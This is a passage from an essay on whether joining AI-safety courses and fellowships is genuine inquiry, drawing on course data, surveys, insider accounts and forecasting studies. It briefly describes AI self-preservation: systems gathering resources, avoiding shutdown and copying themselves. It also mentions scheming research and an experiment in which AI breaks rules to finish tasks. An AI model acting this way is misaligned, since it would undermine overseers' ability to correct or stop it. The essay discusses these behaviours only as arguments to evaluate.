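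*Does anything outside the group check what I learn?* Titelbaum discusses a driver called Roxanne who doesn't know whether her fuel gauge is reliable. Every day she reads the gauge, believes the reading, and on that basis notes that it matches the level in the tank. After a month she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A dipstick would have tested the gauge, because the two readings could have differed. A member is in the same position as Roxanne if she judges a group's teaching by how right it feels after the group has trained her sense of what feels right.

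Outside checks might include predictions that could turn out wrong, experts with no connection to the group, or results that strangers can see. Al-Ghazālī used such a check on the Batinites. For the sake of argument, he accepted their claim to have an infallible teacher, then asked what they had learned from him and gave them some problems. They could not solve the problems and told him to find the teacher himself. "So try them," he writes, "and you will hate them!" He does not describe testing the Sufis in a similar way.

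*What would a newcomer lose by leaving?* If giving up the view would mean losing her friends, income or home, she has a reason to stay convinced whether or not it is true. This raises the proportion of people whom immersion convinces when the view is false. If that proportion rose from 60% to 80% in the earlier example, being convinced would support a credence of 0.22 instead of 0.27, so she would have learned almost nothing from the year. Al-Ghazālī describes hesitating for about six months before he left Baghdad, partly because he was afraid that he would miss his position and find it hard to get back. He took this thought for the voice of Satan, but the worry was reasonable. A newcomer can limit what she would lose by keeping her job and her old friends, and by telling both her friends and the new group that she has not made up her mind.

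*Did I record my view beforehand?* People who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think. A useful record would include the person's credence, her main reasons, the objections she finds strongest and what she expects the group to tell her. The last item matters because, as Salow points out, only arguments better or worse than she expected should move her, and once she has heard them she will find it hard to remember what she expected. Al-Ghazālī reports that his faith in God, prophecy and the Last Day was already certain when he set out, but he wrote this more than ten years after leaving Baghdad, when he had lived as a Sufi for years, and he mentions no earlier record to compare it with.

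## What is known about people who join AI risk courses, reading groups and fellowships

People who want to judge AI risk by taking part can join free courses, student reading groups or paid research fellowships. The organisers publish syllabuses, entry requirements and figures on where participants work afterwards, but they have published very little about what participants believed before they joined and whether those beliefs changed.

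Most of these programmes belong to a field called AI safety, whose members try to prevent advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. A large part of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

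### What joining involves

People usually start with a course run by BlueDot Impact, which has trained about 12,000 people. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course is free and takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants read and write for three hours, then spend two hours on Zoom with about eight others and a facilitator whom BlueDot describes as an AI safety expert.

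BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course has five units. Participants first study the race to build AGI and the causes of AI progress, then the ways AI could do harm, including loss of human control, authoritarian rule and biological weapons, and then strategies for avoiding that harm. The topic "Examining the objections" comes near the end of the fourth unit, just before participants assess the situation for themselves. In the last unit they choose a focus and make a plan. A participant from Nigeria approved of this in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, writing that the course moves deliberately towards "what one can do".

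BlueDot Impact assigns some sceptical reading, but the amount has varied. In one version of its second unit, *Drivers of AI Progress*, the required reading on whether progress will speed up includes a piece on common ground between the camp that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, and a camp that expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. The optional reading includes an essay arguing that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, is implausible. In another version, the piece on common ground is also optional, and the required readings include "The Most Important Time in History Is Now" and an article on how short even the "long" forecasts have become. Participants who did only the required reading for that session would have read nothing by a sceptic.

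Some of BlueDot Impact's more advanced readings question the field's assumptions. In *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, the organisers tell participants that most of their reading so far assumes the problem is who controls AI, and assign an author who doubts that this is the right way to see it. This is real criticism, but it concerns what kind of danger AI poses, and someone who doubts that there is much danger at all would still want to hear from people who share that doubt.

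BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of its applicants. In *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you*, the organisers say they want people who are already taking action, for example by applying for jobs, going to events or talking to people in the field. They suggest that applicants ask themselves whether they will act fully on the course within six months. They advise anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks to take a two-hour introduction first. The main course description is written for people who already think the companies building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well.

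These preferences make sense for an organisation that wants to fill jobs, and BlueDot is open about them. But BlueDot isn't looking for applicants who think the danger is probably exaggerated and want to check. They can read the materials online without applying, but they would miss the discussion and what comes with it, including one-to-one advice, grants for changing career, and a community of thousands of people who want to work on the problem.

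Local groups also use BlueDot's syllabus. One group's *Course Intake Form* asks applicants to commit to a two-hour meeting and three hours of preparation each week for five weeks. Members live near each other, so they can become friends more easily than people on a video call.

Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first course on AI safety in the autumn of 2025, and his head teaching assistant described it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The staff received 274 expressions of interest and chose students partly by how well they reproduced a published result. Those admitted had to reproduce another, with a small change of their own, and finish with a paper and a poster. This makes the course better suited than a discussion group to finding out what is true, because a student who repeats an experiment may discover that it does not work. However, experiments on present AI systems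 bear only indirectly on whether future ones will cause a catastrophe.

The most intensive option is a fellowship such as MATS, in which people do research under a mentor. MATS took about 120 fellows for a twelve-week programme in summer 2026, and its autumn programme lasted ten weeks. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, autumn fellows received $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. They worked mainly in shared offices in Berkeley and London, in what the organisers call a "close-knit cohort". Fellows attend seminars but spend most of their time on a project, so whether they meet a good critic probably depends on their mentor and colleagues.

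MATS asked applicants to its summer programme to rank the risks from AI. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that each answer was scored from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering, to find out whether applicants wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". The score may have had little effect on selection, since MATS later set out to check whether it predicted which applicants mentors favoured. But a programme that gives higher marks to applicants who share its priorities will tend to start with fellows who share them, whatever it teaches.

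Many fellows stay on. MATS reports that it accepts about 80% of those who apply for an extension of at least six months, with $7,680 a month for living costs and housing. A fellow who stopped believing in the risk halfway through would have to consider her income, home and colleagues. But many fellows could earn more at an ordinary technology company, so money alone is unlikely to keep them convinced.

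### Measurements of changed views

The most careful measurement of a change in belief comes from an evening event, not a course. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the book's argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

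Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 people gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change. Newcomers moved most:

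| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if Soares had good arguments, since newcomers had more to learn from them than people who had already taken them into account. We would also expect it if he was simply a persuasive speaker, since newcomers are less able to spot what is missing from a case. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence in them. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker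 could have the same effect. The experts' fall comes from only two people.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. They did not contact people again, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. They acknowledge that some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after such a talk. They also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and someone impressed by how much was new might have underrated what she already knew.

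Before the talk, the median estimate was already in the 40–60% range. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% on a very similar question that left out the assumption about companies. Also before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys differ in date and wording, but the gap is so wide that it must be due in large part to who chose to come, and the talk itself added about six points.

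Evidence about longer programmes is weaker. After the Harvard course, 21 of 69 students answered an informal questionnaire, and the teaching assistant summarised their answers with ChatGPT. Some students said their general stance had not changed radically but they felt better informed. The university's own evaluation had 35 responses, which the teaching assistant describes as very similar. It is not clear from either survey how students' credences changed, and the students who replied may not be typical.

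Organisers of other programmes have mostly tracked participants' careers. BlueDot Impact accepted 342 of the 450 people who applied for its 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that 18 of those accepted were working on AI safety when they applied and that 123 were doing so about two years later. BlueDot found this by searching for people online and surveying them in January 2024.

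Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety after taking BlueDot's course, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. They presumably thought the risk serious before the first session, so the course can have done little to convert them. The other 20 had expressed no such interest. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but it has no comparison group to test this. BlueDot also does not report how many accepted applicants had no interest at the start. If there were 40, the course may have won over half of them, and if there were 200, one in ten.

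The field also grew quickly in those two years, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a general concern. Some of the 85, and perhaps some of the 20, might have entered it anyway. BlueDot could have learned something by following up with the 108 applicants it rejected, though they were probably less suited to the work to begin with.

MATS's figures have the same weaknesses. *Applying to MATS* puts the share of alumni working in AI safety or security at about 80%, but nearly all of them had applied to a demanding research programme in that field. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses about jobs, funding and publications. Its analysts warn that people chose whether to respond, that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and that what alumni credit to MATS is only their own impression. In an earlier survey, reported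 in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, but this doesn't show whether MATS changed anyone's mind about the risk.

None of these measurements separates a programme's effect on people from the effect of who applies and who stays. The audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reaches much the same conclusion about careers. It describes how Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and in January 2024 publicly asked for someone to work out how many would have entered the field without a fellowship. As far as the author could tell, nobody has. The audit calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes, but notes that only 46% of its alumni answered its survey. MATS also combined those who said it had "possibly" made the difference with those who said it "probably" had.

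Even a perfect study of careers would measure belief only indirectly. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe could reasonably spend her life trying to prevent it, and another person might take a job in the field because it is interesting and well paid. Organisers have had practical reasons to count jobs. BlueDot wrote in its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that it runs the course because it wants more people to have a positive impact on important problems, but that this is very difficult to measure directly, so it uses substitutes such as the number of people accepted.

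A better study would not be hard to design. BlueDot has far more applicants than places, so it could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, much as Pakistan allocated its pilgrimage visas. It could ask everyone for their credence when they applied and again a year later. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers would show how much the course changes people's beliefs, but not whether it makes those beliefs more accurate.

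### What insiders report

Without such a study, the best evidence of how people change their minds in these groups is participants' own accounts. Most of the detailed ones are from 2022 and 2023, and the programmes have changed since.

In 2023 a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He had joined through an eight-week introductory reading group called a fellowship. Three months later the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, where almost everyone he met told him AI safety was the most important cause. He did not understand many of their ideas and mostly nodded. He knew he should not change his beliefs much after each conversation, but he went home convinced. Several months later, after rereading some critics of the movement, he decided he had been fooled.

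He thinks retreats have this effect because newcomers hear confident claims for five days, have no time to look up counterarguments, and don't want to contradict their hosts. Once home, he found that people rewarded him for saying he prioritised AI safety and never asked why. When he later expressed doubts, they expected him to justify himself.

He also writes that, at the end of one introductory fellowship he organised, he asked his five participants which problem they thought most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and did not follow up with the other three. If other organisers do the same, a group could come to consist almost entirely of people worried about AI even if its teaching persuaded only a minority. A visitor a year later might take the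 group's agreement as evidence for its views.

Neither had a background in AI, and he concludes that their reasoning had probably gone wrong somewhere. That seems too harsh. People with no medical background form reasonable views about vaccines by relying on doctors, and people can do the same with AI. But many AI researchers think the risk is low, so a newcomer has to decide which experts to rely on, and in these groups her facilitator has usually decided already.

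He weakens his own case in two ways. He suspects that he overestimates the influence of facilitators, since the people who became highly engaged mostly had similar views already. He also organised a retreat for students from four universities and judged that he had not convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously. He felt he had failed, although he knew that convincing people was not supposed to be the goal.

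One reply to his post came from someone who had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. They worried most that they would have had very different views in different company, which is Cohen's worry about Oxford and Harvard. The reply also suggests that organisers drift towards persuasion because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

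Not everyone who completes a programme is convinced. A data scientist who helped run effective altruism groups in Finland wrote in 2022 that she had read two of the best-known books on AI risk and completed a course on AI safety without forming a settled opinion. She knew more about machine learning than most of the enthusiasts she met. In discussions she played the part of an insider, using the field's vocabulary and talking about what "we" should do, and was relieved afterwards that nobody had noticed. Pretending did not make her believe, but it made her real opinions harder to reach, so the course changed only what she would say in that role. She admitted she had also been afraid of concluding that the risk did not matter, because she liked the group.

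When she asked friends what they had read before they became convinced, most said they had always thought the subject important or had found the arguments convincing at once. Her sample was small, as she says, but it agrees with BlueDot's figures, in which most of the people who entered the field had wanted to before the course.

Her account also shows that conversation is a poor guide to belief. A facilitator who listened to her would have counted her as a success, but she had become better at talking about AI risk without coming any closer to an opinion. Pascal had the same trouble telling beginners from believers by their outward acts, since an unbeliever who crosses himself every Sunday might also get better at the gesture without forming an opinion.

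Some participants accept or reject conclusions without having read much. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it had no idea whether people were doing the readings, and often did not know who had attended. It now tracks attendance and asks people to tick off each reading, though they can tick readings they haven't done. Lens Academy, which runs a similar course, has a better check. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant reports that people have to write down everything they can recall of a text before they look at it again. The participant read more actively as a result, expecting to have to reconstruct the argument later. Someone who can reconstruct an argument can explain it to a critic, even if they are wrong to accept it.

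### The charge of insularity

Academic researchers who studied AI safety's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions described the field as a single community held together by shared values and methods. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a campus group, read the forums it recommends, take career advice from the same circle, and end up writing papers for the next student to read. This process could lead people to agree whether or not the field was right.

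In Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford reports that AI safety researchers often work, live and go out with one another, in a few buildings in a few cities, and that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, had spent more than $205 million on AI safety since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Ford argues that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told her that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

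Ford is mainly concerned about the quality of research. Many researchers publish on their own forums, where feedback comes quickly but mostly from people who share their assumptions. She cites scientists who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the research on language in apes fifty years ago. They warned that people already worried about AI may read too much into its behaviour. This would also affect newcomers on a course, because the evidence they see comes through people who expected to find it.

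One reader who replied under the article on Transformer called most of the criticism a few years out of date. The reader wrote that organisers used to recruit mainly among effective altruists but now try to attract outsiders, and that BlueDot advertises on LinkedIn. The reader also pointed to the variety of organisations doing the research, including companies, governments, universities and charities. Another reader said that most MATS fellows publish their work at a major conference, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve academics. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that the community spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

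The replies answer part of the criticism. Conference reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment without sharing the field's worries, but they are seldom asked to judge whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the belief a newcomer wants to test. Advertising on LinkedIn brings in people from other professions, but BlueDot then selects those who are ready to act, so a wider range of applicants need not mean a wider range of opinion on the course.

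AI safety experts also disagree more than it appears from outside. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 of them how they expected advanced AI to develop and what might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and found the experts split on many important questions. All 17 had chosen to work on AI safety, so their disagreements are a poor guide to the views of people who left the field or never joined.

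People who disagree more fundamentally may find it harder to stay. An anonymous reader of Transformer wrote that outsiders who get into these organisations without sharing "the doom thinking" are made to feel crazy or ostracised. Another described people who take the courses, volunteer and get hired, then find the culture closed to them. Both complaints are unverified and are weak evidence. But people who leave for such reasons will not appear among the alumni whose careers the organisers count, and nobody has published a survey of them.

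## Whether joining AI risk communities to see for oneself is inquiry

Unlike Pascal's unbeliever, a student who joins an AI risk course to see for herself has not chosen an answer in advance, so she is not inducing a belief. But if the course would convince her whether or not the danger is real, her conviction is poor evidence, however open her mind was when she signed up. Similarly, a man who wants to know his weight learns no more from a scale stuck at 70 kilograms than a man who hopes to weigh 70.

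Her intention matters more for what she does next. A man who wants to know his weight has a reason to try another scale, while one who hopes to weigh 70 has a reason to avoid it. Someone who wants to find out will therefore still look for critics after the group's answer begins to seem right to her.

### The case for joining

Some arguments about AI risk take hours to understand. For example, many people in the field think that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. This can sound obvious or silly at first. Someone who rejects the argument after five minutes has not inquired into it either, because a newcomer needs time to work out what it assumes, such as that the system pursues one goal consistently over a long period, and whether present systems behave like that.

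Members of a group can also correct each other. A person reading alone might think for years that people could simply unplug a dangerous system. In a reading group, somebody will soon reply that a capable system might have copied itself elsewhere, and she can ask how likely that is. But if most members already think AI is dangerous, they will probably correct bad arguments that it is safe more often than equally bad arguments that it is dangerous. A newcomer can check for this by noticing whether anyone gets corrected for exaggerating the danger.

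People who stay away from these communities also have habits and company that shape their beliefs. Someone whose friends mention AI risk only as a joke has not investigated it, and she would probably think differently if she had different friends. Opinion outside the field has also been changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They may have had reasons other than a fear of extinction, but a student can no longer assume that only campaigners are uneasy.

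These are good reasons to study the subject, but not all of them are reasons to join a community. A student could get much of the benefit from a reading list and two well-informed friends who disagree. Joining adds regular meetings, which help people finish what they start, but also the influences that worry critics.

### The case against

The organisers choose the readings. A newcomer makes friends among people who accept that AI is dangerous, and she may later hope for a job or a reputation that depends on accepting it too. None of these influences is evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and most of them grow stronger the longer she stays.

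A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that people worried about AI have more to lose by changing their minds than sceptics do. If the worried people are right about the danger, they are among the most important people in history, while a sceptical forecaster who raises his estimate to 2% or 3% gives up very little.

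People who dread the conclusion that everyone might die can still have a motive to keep believing it, because they may be reluctant to give up the friends and sense of purpose that came with the belief. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a Berkeley gathering of AI researchers, company executives, activists and funders as warm and chatty, with dread "bordering on panic" just below the surface. Nobody there seems to have wanted the conclusion to be true.

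Joining in good faith is at most an indirect influence on one's beliefs. It becomes more like Pascal's method if the newcomer notices that her doubts have become uncomfortable and starts choosing her company and reading to quiet them. The Finnish data scientist noticed this discomfort in herself and wrote about it publicly, which is a better response than going to more meetings until it passed.

### Sceptics and company employees

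A student who joined a circle of sceptics would face the same difficulty. They would choose her readings too, and she might lose their respect if she became worried. Money is involved on the sceptics' side as well. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI. He grants that well-funded groups also spread the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. A student who knows who pays for an argument can tell where to check it most carefully, but not whether it is sound.

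Others criticise the field without being sceptics about AI's dangers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. They found that the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that AI already causes, and the safety papers more with preventing future risks, though concerns about transparency and weak governance appeared in both. They warn that hostility between the two camps confuses and alienates newcomers, who may meet animosity instead of clear disagreement. A student who joined only one camp might pick up its low opinion of the other before reading the other's work.

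An engineer at an AI company can see things that no course can show her, such as how a new model behaves before its release. Not everyone in the industry thinks the danger is small, even though their salaries depend on their companies staying in business. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an estimate of 25% for an AI disaster within the next few decades from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The most convenient belief for the engineer may be that AI is very dangerous and that careful people like her colleagues should therefore be the ones to build it. That may be true, but if she came to believe it after three years among people whose work depends on that belief, she has as much reason as a course graduate to test it by discussing it with outsiders.

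### Arguments, machines and a way of life

People who say they want to see for themselves may want to see different things, one of which is the arguments. These are fairly easy to check, because a newcomer can explain them to someone who has never attended a meeting. She may not even need to join to find them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to reconstruct the main arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The dispute turned out to be mostly about causes and predictions, such as how controllable very capable systems would be, and less about moral values. An outsider can learn from this what the two sides disagree about, but not who is right.

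She may also want to see how AI systems behave. She can give a system a task and a rule, run it a hundred times and count how often it breaks the rule. A sceptical friend can repeat this with different instructions. They may disagree about whether the system was deceiving them or merely confused, but not about the count. Outsiders can therefore check hands-on experiments better than anything else a community offers. The weakness of these experiments, as with the Harvard course, is that they test only present systems.

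A newcomer has to spend time with a community's members to find out how they treat each other and whether they admit mistakes in private. What she learns may affect how far she trusts their claims, but it is little evidence about AI itself. If al-Ghazālī was right about the Sufis, he could learn what they knew only by living as one of them, whereas living with people in the AI risk community does not give anyone similar insight into what machines will do in 2040. The best argument for religious immersion therefore hardly applies to AI risk, except for people deciding whether to spend their lives in the field.

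### What an outsider can learn

When AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Outside evaluators such as METR, which tests whether advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, also publish reports. By 2026 a student could read far more of this material online than any introductory course has time to assign.

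A company decides which of its own tests to run and report, and outside evaluators generally depend on companies for access. Bad news in a system card deserves more weight than good news, because reporting its own model's misbehaviour goes against a company's interests. Good news may also mean only that the tests missed a problem. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, writers who expect extremely fast progress and writers who expect gradual change agree that AI systems will go on failing to behave as people intend, often in ways that evaluations miss.

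Outsiders can also consult forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which experts estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. For a smaller disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the medians were 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

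Since September 2026 the institute has also published AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks. The end of civilisation is a very unusual thing to forecast, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that although AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, researchers still need to find out how quickly this success declines on unusual ones.

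### Eight weeks with the other side

In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters explained to each other their estimates of various threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but that after four months neither side had persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly taken in the arguments about AI, or that the tournament had the wrong experts.

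The institute designed a second project, an adversarial collaboration, to meet these objections. In this kind of study, opponents have to show that they can state each other's views fairly, and they try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited eleven people worried about AI risk, mostly recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project.

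For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended three sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each participant estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

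| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 (and 1 who corrected a typing error) | 4 |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |

Even this small narrowing had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4's release.

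Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. One reader pointed out, though, that the sceptics' summaries left out an argument the worried participants had put first, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The two groups also agreed more than you would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

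The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said demonstrations would move them more. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%.

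The sceptics spent more than three times the length of BlueDot's 25-hour course on the project, much of it studying the case for concern, and their views hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that the field's arguments win over everyone who studies them. But the sceptics worked from home for hourly pay and had no friends or career in the field to lose, so we can infer little from this about retreats and fellowships. The institute had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, so nobody undecided took part.

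Undecided people may behave differently. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that newcomers to the arguments changed their views much more than people who already knew them well. The two studies measured different people in different ways, but together they suggest that the arguments people hear first influence them much more than those they hear later. If so, a student cannot rely on reading the critics afterwards to undo a one-sided start.

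One commenter thought that if an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, this is an extremely strong sign that it is not good enough. This is less persuasive because superforecasters earned their records mostly on events less than two years away, not on similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress. This gives a newcomer no strong reason to defer to either group.

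The project also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to respond to new information, not because they want to conform. Even so, a student who chooses her peers is partly choosing whose changes of mind will influence her own views, so she faces the circle Pascal described in choosing good company.

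No later study seems to have repeated this design. The closest successor was a two-day workshop in July 2025 for people from the two camps, who later wrote the joint essay in Asterisk. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none, though they still disagreed wildly about the longer term. Meeting the other side seems to help people find exactly where they disagree, which is useful to a newcomer even if nobody changes their mind.

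### A student offered an eight-week course

Suppose a campus group invites Ruth, a biology student, to its eight-week evening course. She has a credence of 0.2 that AI is as dangerous as the organisers think, and she asks the five questions about immersion before she replies.

She begins by estimating how often the course would convince someone like her if the organisers were wrong. They tell her that nine of last term's twelve participants were already worried when they applied and that two of the other three became worried. Three people are too few to give a rate, so she guesses that the course would convince three-quarters of people like her if the organisers are right and, because it is friendly and well taught, half if they are wrong. On these guesses, being convinced would by itself support a credence of only about 0.27. To go higher, she will need particular reasons that she can examine.

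The syllabus leaves objections until week seven, so she will not meet the best critics in time. She asks a computing lecturer who thinks the danger is exaggerated to meet her in weeks two and six. Before the first session she reads a sceptical essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and one from the other side, Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). She may find the sceptics' literature thin. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics have made their case mostly in the popular media and that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically. That is some evidence that the case is weak, but people who think a danger is imaginary also have little reason to write long papers about it.

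The syllabus includes no outside check on the group's views, so Ruth and two other participants rerun a published experiment in which an AI system breaks a rule to finish a task. In their rerun, it breaks the rule in 30 of 100 runs. Her flatmate, who thinks the subject is hype, rewrites the instructions to state the rule more plainly, and the number falls to 4. Both have learned something, because the careless instructions explained most of the rule-breaking but not all of it.

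Ruth would lose nothing by leaving in week one. By week eight she will have friends in the group, and the organisers may be encouraging her to apply for a paid summer fellowship. She decides in advance not to apply for anything until a month after the course ends, and she keeps her place in a biology laboratory.

Finally, she records her credence and her reasons. A single number may not show how little she knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Ruth might likewise record that her evidence supports a probability of at least 0.05 and does not rule out 0.5.

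With these arrangements, taking the course is a reasonable way of finding out. Without them she would still learn the arguments, but her confidence at the end would be a poor guide to how good they are. Suppose she finishes with 0.6 confidence. She explains her two main reasons to the lecturer, who accepts one and finds a gap in the other, and she judges that what remains supports about 0.35. She does not know where the rest of her confidence came from, so she should not yet base a career choice on it.

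### Assigned critics, forecasts, dissent and time away

Organisers could build some of these precautions into their courses. They could assign members to play the critic, but such a member is a poor substitute for a real critic, because he does not know which replies a sceptic would find weak and he still agrees with the rest of the group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend structured disagreement, such as workshops in which opponents examine each other's work. A public debate may be a worse format, and Alexander agrees with Pinker that debating in person is bad for finding the truth. In the institute's project, moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. A course could do the same, and ask the invited critic whether participants had summarised his view correctly.

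Recording forecasts takes little effort. It works best on questions that resolve soon, such as what AI systems will be able to do by next summer, because participants can then see who was right. A forecast about 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, but comparing it with a later one still shows how far a person's view has moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes putting the same question about AI's effect on society to a panel in 2025 and again in 2026. Courses could do this with their graduates.

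Anonymous dissent would help people who doubt but do not want to contradict their hosts. A facilitator could collect everyone's credence on slips of paper each week and read out the range. If two people in a group of eight are below 0.05, a third doubter learns she is not alone. But in so small a group the others can often guess who wrote what, and because anonymity protects only what people report, it does not help someone whose beliefs the group has already changed.

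Time away, such as a month without meetings, is the best test of whether Ruth's confidence depends on reasons or on company. The former president of Columbia's effective altruism group did not come to doubt what he had heard at his retreat until several months afterwards. Time away can also mislead her, because she will forget arguments, including good ones, and her old friends will influence her too. She should therefore reread her notes on both sides before she records her credence again, so that she does not mistake forgetting an argument for having found a flaw in it.
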